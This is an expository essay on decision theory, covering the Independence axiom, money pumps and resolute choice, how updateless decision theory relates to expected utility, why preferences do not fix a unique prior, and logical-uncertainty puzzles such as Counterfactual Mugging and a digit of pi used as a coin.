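They can say that the description of the outcomes leaves out fairness. Abigail gets the treat whether she wins a coin toss or her mother just hands it to her, but the toss gives both children a fair chance, and without it Benjamin has a grievance. If the fair outcome is worth 1.5, whichever child wins, and the unfair one is worth 1, the mother is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 2012 LessWrong post in which Benja Fallenstein gave this answer about a parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a car. Fallenstein argued that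 if the parent cares about the coin toss, the description of the outcome should include it.

In the comments under Ihor's post, Elliott Thornley defended Independence in the same way against the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles. One can present the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of euros.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
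|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most people choose A over B but D over C. Yet A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A matches C and B matches D, so Independence requires anyone who chooses A to choose C. Thornley replied that a person who chooses B and draws ticket 1 may be especially disappointed, because they had only a 1% chance of getting nothing, and that getting nothing with that disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it.

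Another commenter proposed testing this explanation by having the money go to a charity and making sure the chooser would never find out how much it got. The chooser would then have no disappointment to avoid. One reader answered that he would still pick A and D. The commenter who proposed the test noted a problem with it: people may think a charity's first million does more good than later ones.

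Ihor objected that anyone can reconcile any choice with Independence by adding detail to the outcomes, so the axiom would then rule nothing out. He was criticizing the axiom as people usually apply it, to money, goods or lives.

UDT limits how far this redescription can go, because the execution history of a world program includes everything that happens in that world but leaves out what happens in other worlds. Coin tosses, grievances and disappointment are all part of the history, so a mother who cares about fairness can have separable preferences over histories.

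A change to the fruit example shows the part of the problem that redescription cannot solve. Suppose the agent sees how the coin landed and then chooses a fruit. It could take an apple after either result, or an apple after heads and an orange after tails. Apart from the agent's own thoughts about tails, the heads program has the same history under both policies: the coin lands heads and the agent takes an apple. An agent with the preferences in the fruit table nevertheless scores the policies 1 and 1.5. Someone could add "and an orange in the tails world" to the description of the heads world, but then its term would really be about both worlds. If that were allowed, any preferences would count as separable.

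In a 2010 post that *On The Independence Axiom* discusses, a LessWrong contributor called Academian offered another defence of Independence, suggesting that a parent may prefer the coin toss slightly, but not enough to give up any chance of something important. Treating the parent as indifferent would then do little harm. Ihor accepted this for small preferences but thought a change in how much risk someone should take could be too large to ignore. Dai's agent, who pays a penny for the opaque box, is a modest example of the same point.

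### Money pumps and plans

Dai had already answered the simplest money-pump argument by pointing out that it needs circular preferences, and those in the fruit table are not circular. But someone can also exploit an agent by waiting for events to change what it wants. In Machina's story, Benjamin gets his mother to confirm that she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to Abigail. When he loses the toss and she is about to give Abigail the treat, he reminds her of what she said and demands another toss.

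If the mother looks only at what she can still do, she has reason to grant Benjamin's demand. She still has the treat and a coin, and she still prefers tossing the coin to giving Abigail the treat. So she tosses again, and whichever child loses can make the same demand. If each toss costs a penny, she may pay any number of pennies for the fair toss she had at the start.

*On The Independence Axiom* traces the general argument to Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that two principles together imply Independence. The first, dynamic consistency, means carrying out the plan you made. The second, which Hammond called consequentialism (not the ethical theory of that name), means choosing only by what is still possible. Suppose a coin decides whether you will choose between A and B or get C. Consequentialism implies that C cannot affect your choice once you are choosing between A and B. Dynamic consistency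 requires your original plan to agree with that choice, so C cannot affect the plan either.

An agent that violates Independence must therefore give up one of these principles. Machina gave up consequentialism. In his example, Benjamin's mother tells him that he has had his chance, because the risk that Abigail ran still matters to her after the coin has landed. In Edward McClennen's similar theory of resolute choice, from 1990, an agent chooses the best plan for the whole sequence of events and then follows it without reconsidering.

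An updateless agent behaves like this because it compares whole policies. Suppose each toss lowers the mother's utility by 0.01. Tossing once and keeping to the result is worth 1.49, while always tossing twice is worth 1.48, because the second toss doesn't make the chances any more equal. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat because she still gives weight to the world in which Benjamin won.

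Instead of being resolute, the mother could predict what she will want later and plan around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Knowing that she would give in to Benjamin, she might pay a neighbour to take the coin away after the first toss. Ihor at first wrote that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knows in advance what choices it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The mother meets this definition because she could have had a single toss without paying the neighbour. Ihor accepted this and added a note to the post.

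Thornley also raised a dilemma for resolute choice, taken from Johan Gustafsson. If the mother still wants to toss again when she hands over the treat, she is acting against her own preferences. If she no longer wants to, her preferences have changed, and her conduct does not defend the ones she started with. An updateless mother can reject both descriptions, because her preferences are about policies and she ranks "toss once and stop" highest both before and after the coin lands. Ihor gave a parallel answer for a theory he favours, which ranks strategies by the long-run growth of wealth. These answers work only if a preference that covers events known not to have happened can be a preference about what to do now. A commenter who thought that giving up consequentialism meant "leaving money on the table" was in effect assuming that it cannot be.

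The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, gives another argument for Independence, one that does not involve time. He starts from the condition that if M is better than L and N is better than K, then a gamble between M and N must be at least as good as a gamble between L and K with the same odds. His argument also uses some further conditions.

Dai's fruit agent violates Pruss's condition. Suppose that adding a sweet to a piece of fruit makes it very slightly better. The agent likes apples and oranges equally, so an apple with a sweet is better than either plain fruit. But getting an apple with a sweet in both worlds scores barely more than 1, while getting a plain apple in one world and a plain orange in the other scores 1.5, so the agent turns down an option that looks better in each world.

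Keeping to a plan does not help here, since there is only one choice to make. The agent's defender has to say that "better" described what the agent prefers when it gets the same thing in both worlds, and that this does not settle what the agent wants in one world when it gets something different in the other. That answer is consistent, but it amounts to rejecting Independence again. Anyone who finds Pruss's condition obvious will not accept the answer.

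### Whether UDT violates Independence

Ihor cited UDT in support of his view that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. His post quotes a 2022 comment by the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant that every argument for utility he knows of assumes you stop caring about worlds your observations have ruled out. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. Ihor inferred that updating and Independence are equivalent, and that research on UDT had reached the same conclusion he had.

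In the comments under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the axiom. In his 2009 post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he had argued that the axiom fails when people are uncertain about who or where they are. Nesov replied that the axiom is only an approximation for any kind of uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Dai published UDT two months later. He had used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and he added in 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found the right way to handle it.

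Another commenter doubted that UDT violates Independence. He argued that an updateless agent obeys the axiom when choosing a policy, even though a single choice may seem to violate it. The agent has a numerical utility function, though not over the same things as an ordinary agent's.

Counterfactual Mugging supports him. Whether Dai's AI pays after heads depends on how the tails program works, but the AI's utility is still a sum with one term for each program. The tails program matters because the AI's output affects the balance there. A dollar after heads is worth the same whatever happens after tails. If this is the kind of trade between worlds that Nesov meant, it does not require violating Independence.

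The fruit agent also has a numerical utility function and chooses whole policies, but its utility function is not a sum over worlds. The critic's argument does show that UDT obeys one form of Independence. UDT averages U over the possibilities given by the mathematical intuition, so an agent's preference between two vectors of histories does not change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. But Dai asked about Independence between the worlds inside a single vector, and an agent can satisfy one form while violating the other.

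In reply, Ihor agreed that an updateless agent could satisfy Independence over policies, and that its apparent violations at single choices could come from looking at one part of a policy in isolation. He said he was criticizing the axiom as economists apply it to individual gambles. He added that Independence might always hold at some more abstract level, but questioned whether this was useful in practice.

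Elsewhere in the thread, he distinguished two questions: how an agent evaluates a range of possible results, and how it works out which results an act would lead to. He said that the debate about Independence concerns the first and UDT the second, and that any answer to one could go with any answer to the other. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that research on UDT had arrived at his conclusion about Independence, but it fits Dai's algorithm well. UDT permits non-separable preferences without requiring them, since Dai's AI and the fruit agent can run the same code with different utility functions, only one of which is a sum over worlds.

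## Why separable preferences do not fix a unique probability

Dai's AI adds half of its balance after heads to half of its balance after tails, so its preferences are a sum over worlds. Each term is a probability times a utility, and the AI's choices depend only on the product. Someone who knew every choice it would make about these balances still could not work out how much of each term was probability, so they could not infer from the two halves that the AI believes the coin is fair.

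### Rescaling a world

Multiplying the weight of the heads program by 4 and dividing every utility in that program by 4 leaves their product unchanged. The weights are now 2 and 0.5, and dividing both by their sum, 2.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares the two versions in Counterfactual Mugging, where b is the final balance in dollars.

| | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Utility of b after heads | Utility of b after tails | Total for paying | Total for refusing |
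|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | b | b | 5,050 | 100 |
| After rescaling | 0.8 | 0.2 | b/4 | b | 2,020 | 40 |

Both totals are 40% of their former size, which is only a change of unit. An AI with the numbers in the second row pays Omega and agrees with Dai's AI about every other choice that affects these balances. Yet Dai's AI thinks the coin is fair and values a dollar equally after either result, while the other AI is 80% sure of heads and values a dollar after heads a quarter as much as a dollar after tails.

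Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general rule, which the economist Edi Karni has often pointed out. Pick any positive number for each world: a1 for the first, a2 for the second, and so on. The new weight and utility for the first world are

p1′ = a1p1 / (a1p1 + a2p2 + …) and u1′ = u1 / a1

and the other worlds follow the same pattern. Every product is now the old product divided by the same sum, so no choice changes. Since the numbers a1, a2 and so on can be anything above zero, any set of positive weights can take the place of the original ones. Heads could have a weight of one in a million, provided that dollars after heads were valuable enough to make up for it.

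Rescaling cannot reduce a world's weight to zero if the agent prefers some outcomes in that world to others, because a weight of zero would erase the preference. But if the agent does not care what happens in a world, the weight can be anything, including zero. So if a world program is missing from the list in a UDT agent's code, one cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether its programmers thought that world impossible or just did not care about it.

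Comparing utilities between people raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have the same preferences about three holidays, and about lotteries over them, even if one would be delighted with the best holiday and the other would find it merely the least bad. Their preferences do not put their utilities on a common scale. Similarly, an agent's choices show how it ranks the outcomes within each world and how much it would give up in one world for a gain in another. That exchange rate combines the weights of the two worlds with the scales of their utilities.

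Agents that update have this problem too. In the umbrella example, if we double the weight of both rainy worlds and halve the utilities in them, getting soaked still has a utility of 0, but carrying an umbrella now has a utility of 3 in the rain and 6 in the dry.

| | Chance of rain before looking | Chance of rain after seeing a dark sky | Umbrella, after looking | No umbrella, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
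| Original numbers | 0.30 | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |
| After rescaling | 0.46 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

In both rows, she takes the umbrella after conditioning on the dark sky, but would leave it at home if she had to choose before looking. The dark sky also multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5 in both rows, because both rainy worlds got the same factor. With a separate factor for each of the four worlds, this multiplier could change as well. An observer who saw only her choices could not tell whether her confidence in rain had risen from 30% to 60% or from 46% to 75%.

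So the lack of a unique probability cannot by itself distinguish an updateless agent from an ordinary one, though it lasts longer in the updateless agent. Once the woman is standing in the rain, both rows give rain a probability of one, and their earlier disagreement no longer matters. An updateless agent keeps using its original weights, so the ambiguity in them never shrinks.

### How Savage got a single probability

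Savage infers people's beliefs from the bets they choose. If someone prefers a bet that pays $10 if it rains to one that pays $10 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference holds only if $10 is worth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely might still bet on it because she would need the money for a taxi if it rained.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function because it assumes that each consequence is equally good in every state. This assumption rules out rescaling utility in some states but not others, so only one set of probabilities fits the person's choices.

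Two of Savage's axioms seem to justify this treatment. Under the first, an agent who prefers one consequence to another also prefers it given any event that matters to her choices. Under the second, the prize does not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. The rescaled AI satisfies both axioms. It prefers more money after heads and after tails, and the size of the prize never changes which side of the coin it would rather bet on. Yet a dollar is worth four times as much to it after tails as after heads. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the assumption of state-independent utility does not follow from the axioms and is "devoid of behavioral content". Infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, and Savage's theorem selects one of them by convention.

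Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can give more than one answer, using an example with two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. In a simpler version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader's utility is proportional to her wealth in dollars. She is indifferent between receiving $1 if the rate is 100 and receiving $1 if it is 200. Anyone who assumes that a dollar is equally good at both rates will infer that she gives each rate a probability of one half.

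If she is offered bets in yen instead, she is indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second, since each is worth $1. An observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same to her at both rates will infer that she assigns the first rate a probability of two-thirds. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency. The observer could try to settle the matter by asking which currency better tracks the things she wants to buy, but that is a question about her values, and the observer hoped to learn her beliefs without answering it.

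### A husband's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). He gave the example of a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she dies, he may value money differently.

Baccelli makes the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Baccelli stipulates Mr Smith's actual beliefs and then checks whether Savage's method recovers them under several assumptions about how grief affects him.

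Suppose he thinks survival and death are equally likely, and that he would become more cautious if she died. To him, x dollars are worth x if she lives and the square root of x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the 10% bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9, the 10% bet is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. His preferred bet changes with the prize, which violates one of Savage's axioms, so at least the decision theorist would notice something was wrong.

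The problem is worse if the man would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death. A dollar bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 to him, and a dollar bet on her death is worth 0.25. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and the method implies that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. She might agree to the operation because of a figure he does not believe. If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, he would still satisfy the axioms, and the method would imply that he thinks her death impossible.

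Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences wrongly, because "$50 and his wife has died" and "$50 and she has lived" are different consequences for Mr Smith. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and she has lived" even if she dies. Redescribing every example in this way would also mean that no preference could count as state-dependent.

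UDT has Savage's redescription built in, because a history of the heads program contains a coin that landed heads and so cannot also be a history of the tails program. Sharing one utility function u across all worlds is therefore not enough to turn an updateless agent's weights into a definite prior. A function that counts dollars at full value in tails histories and at a quarter of that value in heads histories is still a single function on histories. Getting a unique prior requires picking out some feature of the histories, such as the final balance, and assuming that equal balances are equally good in every world. Dai's program does value balances this way, but only because he wrote the AI's preferences that way, and the AI's choices do not establish it.

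The statistician Herman Rubin reached a related result in 1987, when he looked for axioms of rationality weak enough to allow a consistent alternative to maximising expected utility. He did not find one, because his agents still maximised a weighted sum over states. But his axioms did not separate the weights from the utilities, a result he called "the nonseparability of utility from prior" in his paper's title. Deriving a sum over worlds therefore takes much weaker assumptions than deriving a probability for each world.

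### Mixing probability with desirability

Rescaling works because the agent chooses only what happens in each world, never which world is real. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, the agent also compares the worlds themselves, and this leaves a different kind of ambiguity.

Jeffrey ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes this for two incompatible propositions A and B as

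Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A, given A or B) + Des(B) × P(B, given A or B).

If an agent prefers A to B and learns that A is more likely than B, "A or B" becomes more desirable to it. Probabilities therefore affect how the agent ranks propositions, even when it has no bets to consider.

Rescaling would change such a ranking. With a balance of $100 in both programs, Dai's AI finds heads and tails equally good. The rescaled AI scores heads at 25 and tails at 100, so it would much rather learn that the coin had landed tails. In Jeffrey's theory those are different preferences, but an agent that can only choose what to do after each result cannot act on the difference.

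According to Samet and Schmeidler (2019), Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two measures represents the agent's ranking. A measure gives each proposition a size, and the sizes of incompatible propositions add up. Nesov worked with such a ratio on LessWrong in 2009. His measure P is the ordinary probability, and his measure Q is a proposition's probability multiplied by its desirability, V, so V is Q divided by P. If all the utilities are positive, one can choose their unit so that Q sums to one over all the worlds, giving Q the mathematical form of a probability too.

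Suppose two worlds have weights of 0.5 each and utilities of 3 and 1. The products are 1.5 and 0.5, and dividing them by their sum gives Q the values 0.75 and 0.25. We now replace P with the average of P and Q.

| | P | Q | Desirability, Q/P | New P | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 1.2 |
| Second world | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Either world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

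The agent now thinks the first world is more likely than the second, and the difference in utility between them is smaller. The ranking is the same, and would be with any number of worlds, because a proposition whose desirability was V now has desirability 2V/(1 + V), which increases with V.

Averaging is one case of the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

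Here a, b, c and d are constants. The ranking stays the same if ad − bc is greater than zero and cV(A) + d is positive for every proposition A with positive probability. For the new probabilities to sum to one, cV + d must equal one for the proposition that is true in every world. In the example, a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 1/2. If c = 0, the probabilities stay the same, and only the zero point and unit of utility change.

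The transformation is far more restrictive than rescaling. It multiplies each world's weight by a factor that depends only on how good that world is, so the ratio of weights between two equally good worlds cannot change. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique, because any other value of c would make the factor negative for some worlds.

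Nesov also pointed out that some priors cannot represent a given preference. Suppose that worlds A, B and C have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and utilities of 4, 3 and 1. The desirability of "A or C" is 1.6 and that of "B or C" is about 2.1, so the agent prefers "B or C" even though it prefers A to B. An agent that gave the three worlds equal weights could not have both preferences, because if it preferred A to B, the average of A and C would be higher than the average of B and C. Nesov concluded that the prior is as much a part of an agent's preferences as its utility function is, and that choosing a prior means formalising part of what the agent wants.

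In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Demski (2018) presents the transformation geometrically, an idea he credits to Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow with horizontal component P and vertical component Q. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and placing the arrows of two incompatible propositions end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other". Rotating the whole diagram preserves the order of the slopes, as long as no arrow rotates past the vertical.

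In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely whichever path she takes, and she has not yet chosen a path. Turning the diagram by 30 degrees and rescaling the new probabilities to sum to one gives these results.

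| Path and world | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Going left is still the better choice, with a value of 0.97 compared with 0.29 for going right (previously 0.25 and −0.25). But the traveller now holds the strange belief that she is 75% likely to be in Right World if she goes left and only 31% likely if she goes right.

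A commenter asked how her choice could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was peculiar but said that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. Savage's axioms exclude it, which Demski thought was cheating. Another commenter suggested that if she believes the two worlds are equally likely whichever path she takes, her probabilities should respect that. The rotated probabilities don't, which is a reasonable ground for preferring the original ones, but this argument depends on already knowing one of her beliefs.

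Demski nevertheless thinks that Jeffrey's approach fits the way people think better than von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. With Jeffrey's approach, people only need to compare events given their current beliefs, which he finds much easier than comparing complete descriptions of worlds, as a utility function requires. The approach also does not take probabilities as given, so it leaves some leeway between probability and preference, which he illustrates with the rotation.

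### Which ambiguity belongs to which form of UDT

In the general form of UDT, the weights on world programs are inside U. If U is a sum over worlds, the programmers have fixed each term but not the weight within it, because the weight and the utility can be rescaled without changing their product. The agent can choose without knowing the weight. Baccelli describes economists who are content not to split such terms into probability and utility, since the terms alone are enough to predict much of what people do. Baccelli rejects this approach because the aim was to find out what people believe. An agent that only needs to pick a policy doesn't have that reason to split the terms.

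The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation acts on a different part of the general form. It requires a probability for each result of a policy, and in the general form only the mathematical intuition provides these. If Omega predicts correctly 90% of the time, paying averages 4,550 and refusing averages 600. One extreme version of the transformation uses Q as the probability and −1/V as the desirability. The totals become −1/4,550 for paying and −1/600 for refusing, so the AI still pays, but its probability that Omega would wrongly expect a refuser to pay rises from 10% to 85%.

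The transformation has two limits. The new utility function, −1/U, is no longer a sum over worlds, so anyone who requires one must reject it. And if the mathematical intuition assigns only probabilities of zero or one to how the programs will run under a policy, the transformation cannot change them. An agent with enough computing power to run every program to the end would therefore avoid this ambiguity, but rescaling would still affect it as much as before.

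The prior-based form is open to both changes. It ranks policies by the utility expected if the agent follows them, much as Jeffrey ranks propositions. In XOR Blackmail, the transformation could make the probability of termites depend on whether the owner's policy is to pay. *UDT1.01* already lets the probability of a letter depend on the policy, so its formulas do not exclude this without the added assumption that a policy about letters has no effect on termites. Rescaling needs no such connection, because it changes the weight of the termite worlds by the same factor under every policy and adjusts the utilities there to match.

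### What might single out one probability

The most natural reply is that probabilities have to fit the facts. About half of all fair coin tosses land heads, so an AI that was 80% sure of heads would be wrong far more often than it expected. One commenter under Demski's post preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on coherent belief and brings in utility only later. The need to fit the facts is a good reason to describe Dai's AI with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. It helps less with a prior over entire universes, because nobody can count how often each one turns out to be real. The reply is also about what an agent ought to believe, so it doesn't answer Mrs Smith's question about what her husband actually believed.

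An observer could also ask a person which events he thinks are likelier. Some theorists accept such judgments as evidence alongside the person's preferences. The philosopher James Joyce (1999) gave this idea a formal basis by proving a theorem in the style of Bolker's that starts from both probability and preference instead of extracting one from the other. If people have degrees of confidence that exist apart from their choices, their beliefs are definite even when many probabilities fit those choices, though observers can't identify the beliefs from the choices alone.

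One can look for a program's prior in its code, and a program in the prior-based form does store one. Dai's Counterfactual Mugging program contains the number ½ twice, but a programmer could delete both and have the AI add the two balances. The AI would make the same choices, and it would be hard to argue that the deletion had removed a belief about the coin.

Usefulness is another possible reason to choose one probability over others. A comment under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggested that evolution would have favoured people who shared a prior as far as possible and kept their differences in their utilities, because they could then tell each other their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. That would explain why a population settled on one way of dividing its preferences into probabilities and utilities, but it would not show that the other ways were mistaken.

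Economists have mostly looked for richer evidence about preferences. Jacques Drèze, for example, proposed studying agents who can influence the event in question, since what they do to bring it about shows how much they want it. Baccelli replies that Mr Smith cannot influence the operation. An updateless agent likewise cannot influence the weights on its world programs, because its policy affects only how the programs run.

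Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking about hypothetical lotteries in which the chances are given. Mr Smith would consider outcomes such as "$50 and she has lived" and "$50 and she has died", each with a stated probability. Suppose he would enjoy everything half as much after her death. If he is told to assume that her chances are even, he says that an extra $10 if she lives is as good as an extra $20 if she dies. His own beliefs do not affect this answer, so the factor of two must come from his utilities. Suppose he also values a dollar on her survival twice as much as a dollar on her death in his real bets. His utilities already account for that difference, so he must think her chances really are even.

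The method corrects Savage's mistake about this husband if his hypothetical and actual preferences match on what he would want after each result. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method cannot recover his probability, but it can show that he is indifferent to money in that case and need not think her death impossible. However, the method relies on some preferences that could never be choices. He would have to compare a lottery in which she has a 90% chance of living with one in which she has a 20% chance, and nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli accepts this limitation and argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some similar way.

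One could ask Karni and Schmeidler's questions of an updateless agent with a stored prior by telling it to assume different chances for each world. An agent in the general form could not answer them. It would need to say how good it would be if the heads program were the real one and the tails program were not, but U only assigns a value to what happens in all the programs together.

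## Whether an updateless agent has only mathematical beliefs

An agent in the general form of UDT never needs to say how likely it is that the heads program is the real one. This is why Dai could claim that an updateless agent has beliefs about mathematics but none about empirical matters. He did not set out the argument in steps, but his 2009 algorithm suggests these:

1. Every possible universe is a definite program.
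2. How such a program would run if the agent followed a given policy is a mathematical fact.
3. The probabilities that the agent uses to choose a policy are all about how its programs would run.
4. The agent does not need a probability that any one program is the real one, because its utility function covers all of them together.

If all four are true, every probability that guides the agent's choice is a probability of something mathematical.

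### What becomes of "it is raining"

In the umbrella example, an agent that can trace the four world programs can be certain that it rains in two of them. "It is raining" is then incomplete until someone specifies which program, much as "the total is even" is incomplete until someone specifies which total. Adding "here" does not complete it, because two of the programs call S with the input "dark sky" and it rains in only one of those two.

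An ordinary agent would say that rain is 60% likely, but the updateless agent has only the weights used to calculate that figure. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about uncertainty in mathematics, made the general point that if an agent considers enough possible worlds, a box is empty in some and full in others. "Is this box empty?" then becomes a question about which of those worlds the agent is in. LessWrong contributors call this kind of uncertainty indexical.

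An agent can nevertheless behave as if it had ordinary beliefs about such things. In the second example of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the AI wants the highest average score over all of them. In Dai's sample run, it states 0.5 before the first draw and 0.444 after seeing a red ball.

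The AI's output after one red ball affects only the runs that begin with a red ball. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those runs, and a logarithmic score is highest when the stated probability equals the true fraction. The AI can therefore derive 4/9 as a theorem about a set of programs, without assigning a probability to its own urn producing a red ball next. An observer would still think that the AI had updated its belief about the next ball.

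### The probabilities that remain

UDT1 still multiplies probabilities by utilities. Dai meant this only as a placeholder, but as long as it remains, the theory separates beliefs from values in the ordinary way. An AI in Counterfactual Mugging might be 90% sure that Omega_Predict would return "give $100", then study the code for longer and become 99% sure without any change to its utility function. Its estimate concerns a definite fact about what the code would return, so it can be mistaken.

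Nesov thought these probabilities serve as a prior. He argued on LessWrong that if an agent could immediately see how every program runs, its mathematical intuition would need to supply only the axioms of logic. When the agent can't see this, its intuition distributes probability over execution histories much as an ordinary agent's prior distributes it over possible worlds. He therefore found it more natural to compare possible worlds with execution histories than with world programs. The contributor he was debating replied that the mathematical intuition is part of the solution to a decision problem, not part of its statement. On this view, the programmers choose which worlds the agent cares about, and the intuition then has to be correct about the mathematics.

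That reply identifies a real difference, since further calculation can show that the intuition was wrong but not that the programmers should have cared about other worlds. Nesov's comparison still usefully shows that the amount of uncertainty in the intuition depends on how the programmers describe the worlds. A programmer could describe Counterfactual Mugging with a single program that computes the whole history of the universe, including the coin flip, from its laws and starting conditions, instead of with separate programs for heads and tails. The coin can land only one way in that program. An agent that could not run the program far enough to see the coin land would give heads a probability of one half, and this would be a belief about mathematics.

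An agent with only mathematical beliefs may have opinions about rain. These opinions are either estimates of how a given program runs or weights in its utility function. The difference can affect its choices, because its mathematical intuition improves as it calculates, but the agent never conditions on what it observes.

### A calculator that is right 99% of the time

Nesov devised a problem in which an observation is also the result of a calculation. A student has to say whether a formula, Q, is even. Q is too complicated for her to work out, and she has no reason to expect one answer over the other. She types the formula into an old calculator, which shows the correct parity 99% of the time and otherwise makes a random error. It displays "even". Omega then asks her what Omega should write on her test sheet in the counterfactual worlds where the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula.

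A simple argument for "even" is that she is 99% sure Q is even, and the parity of a formula cannot differ from one world to another. If she is right, the calculators that displayed "odd" were wrong.

An updateless agent compares policies using the weights from before it saw the display.

| Parity of Q | Display | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 |
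| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 |

Among the worlds with an "odd" display, those where "odd" is correct have a total weight of 0.495, and those where "even" is correct have a total weight of 0.005. Following the display in every world gives the right answer 99% of the time, while writing "even" in every world gives it only 50%. The updateless agent therefore tells Omega to write "odd", even though its own display shows "even".

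This calculation assumes that Omega makes its offer in worlds with an "even" display whichever parity Q has. One commenter analysed a different rule, under which Omega visits a single world at random. If Q is even, Omega has a 99% chance of arriving where the display says "even", but her answer then affects only the 1% of worlds where it says "odd". If Q is odd, the two percentages are swapped. Each answer gains 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, so they tie. Several readers complained that Nesov had not said how Omega chooses its counterfactual, and the tie shows that this matters, although writing "even" is not the better answer under either rule.

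The display is evidence about mathematics, and an ordinary agent would use it to raise its confidence that Q is even from 50% to 99%. The updateless agent also makes good use of the calculator, because its policy is to write down whatever it sees. But it chose that policy using a probability of 50%, and the display does not change that probability. Observation can therefore guide an agent's answers to mathematical questions without changing the mathematical beliefs behind its policy.

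Nesov extended this to a case where the student had used a method that fails once in a trillion times, while her counterpart in the other world had only a calculator that fails once in ten. He thought an updateless agent should still go by the calculator in that other world. He thought the same applies to a proof, since nobody can be certain of having proved something correctly. If he is right, an agent's own reasoning is more like its observations than Dai's claim suggests.

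### A coin made from a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over $100 if it was even.

To make this a single event, suppose the agent cares about only one world program, which always uses this digit. With the same starting balance of $100 and a perfectly reliable Omega, an agent that has not calculated the digit gets different totals from one that has.

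| | Probability that the digit is even | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calculating the digit | 0.5 | 5,050 | 100 |
| After calculating the digit | 1 | 0 | 100 |

With a real coin, Dai's AI pays even after seeing heads, because neither observation nor calculation can change the two weights of one half in its utility function. Here the weights come from the mathematical intuition, and the AI no longer has them once it calculates the digit. An agent built to Dai's design therefore updates on its own calculations but not on its observations.

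This might seem to do the agent no harm. Before Nesov wrote the post, another contributor argued to him that an agent should calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts that the agent will calculate it, find that it is odd and pay, so Omega hands over the $10,000.

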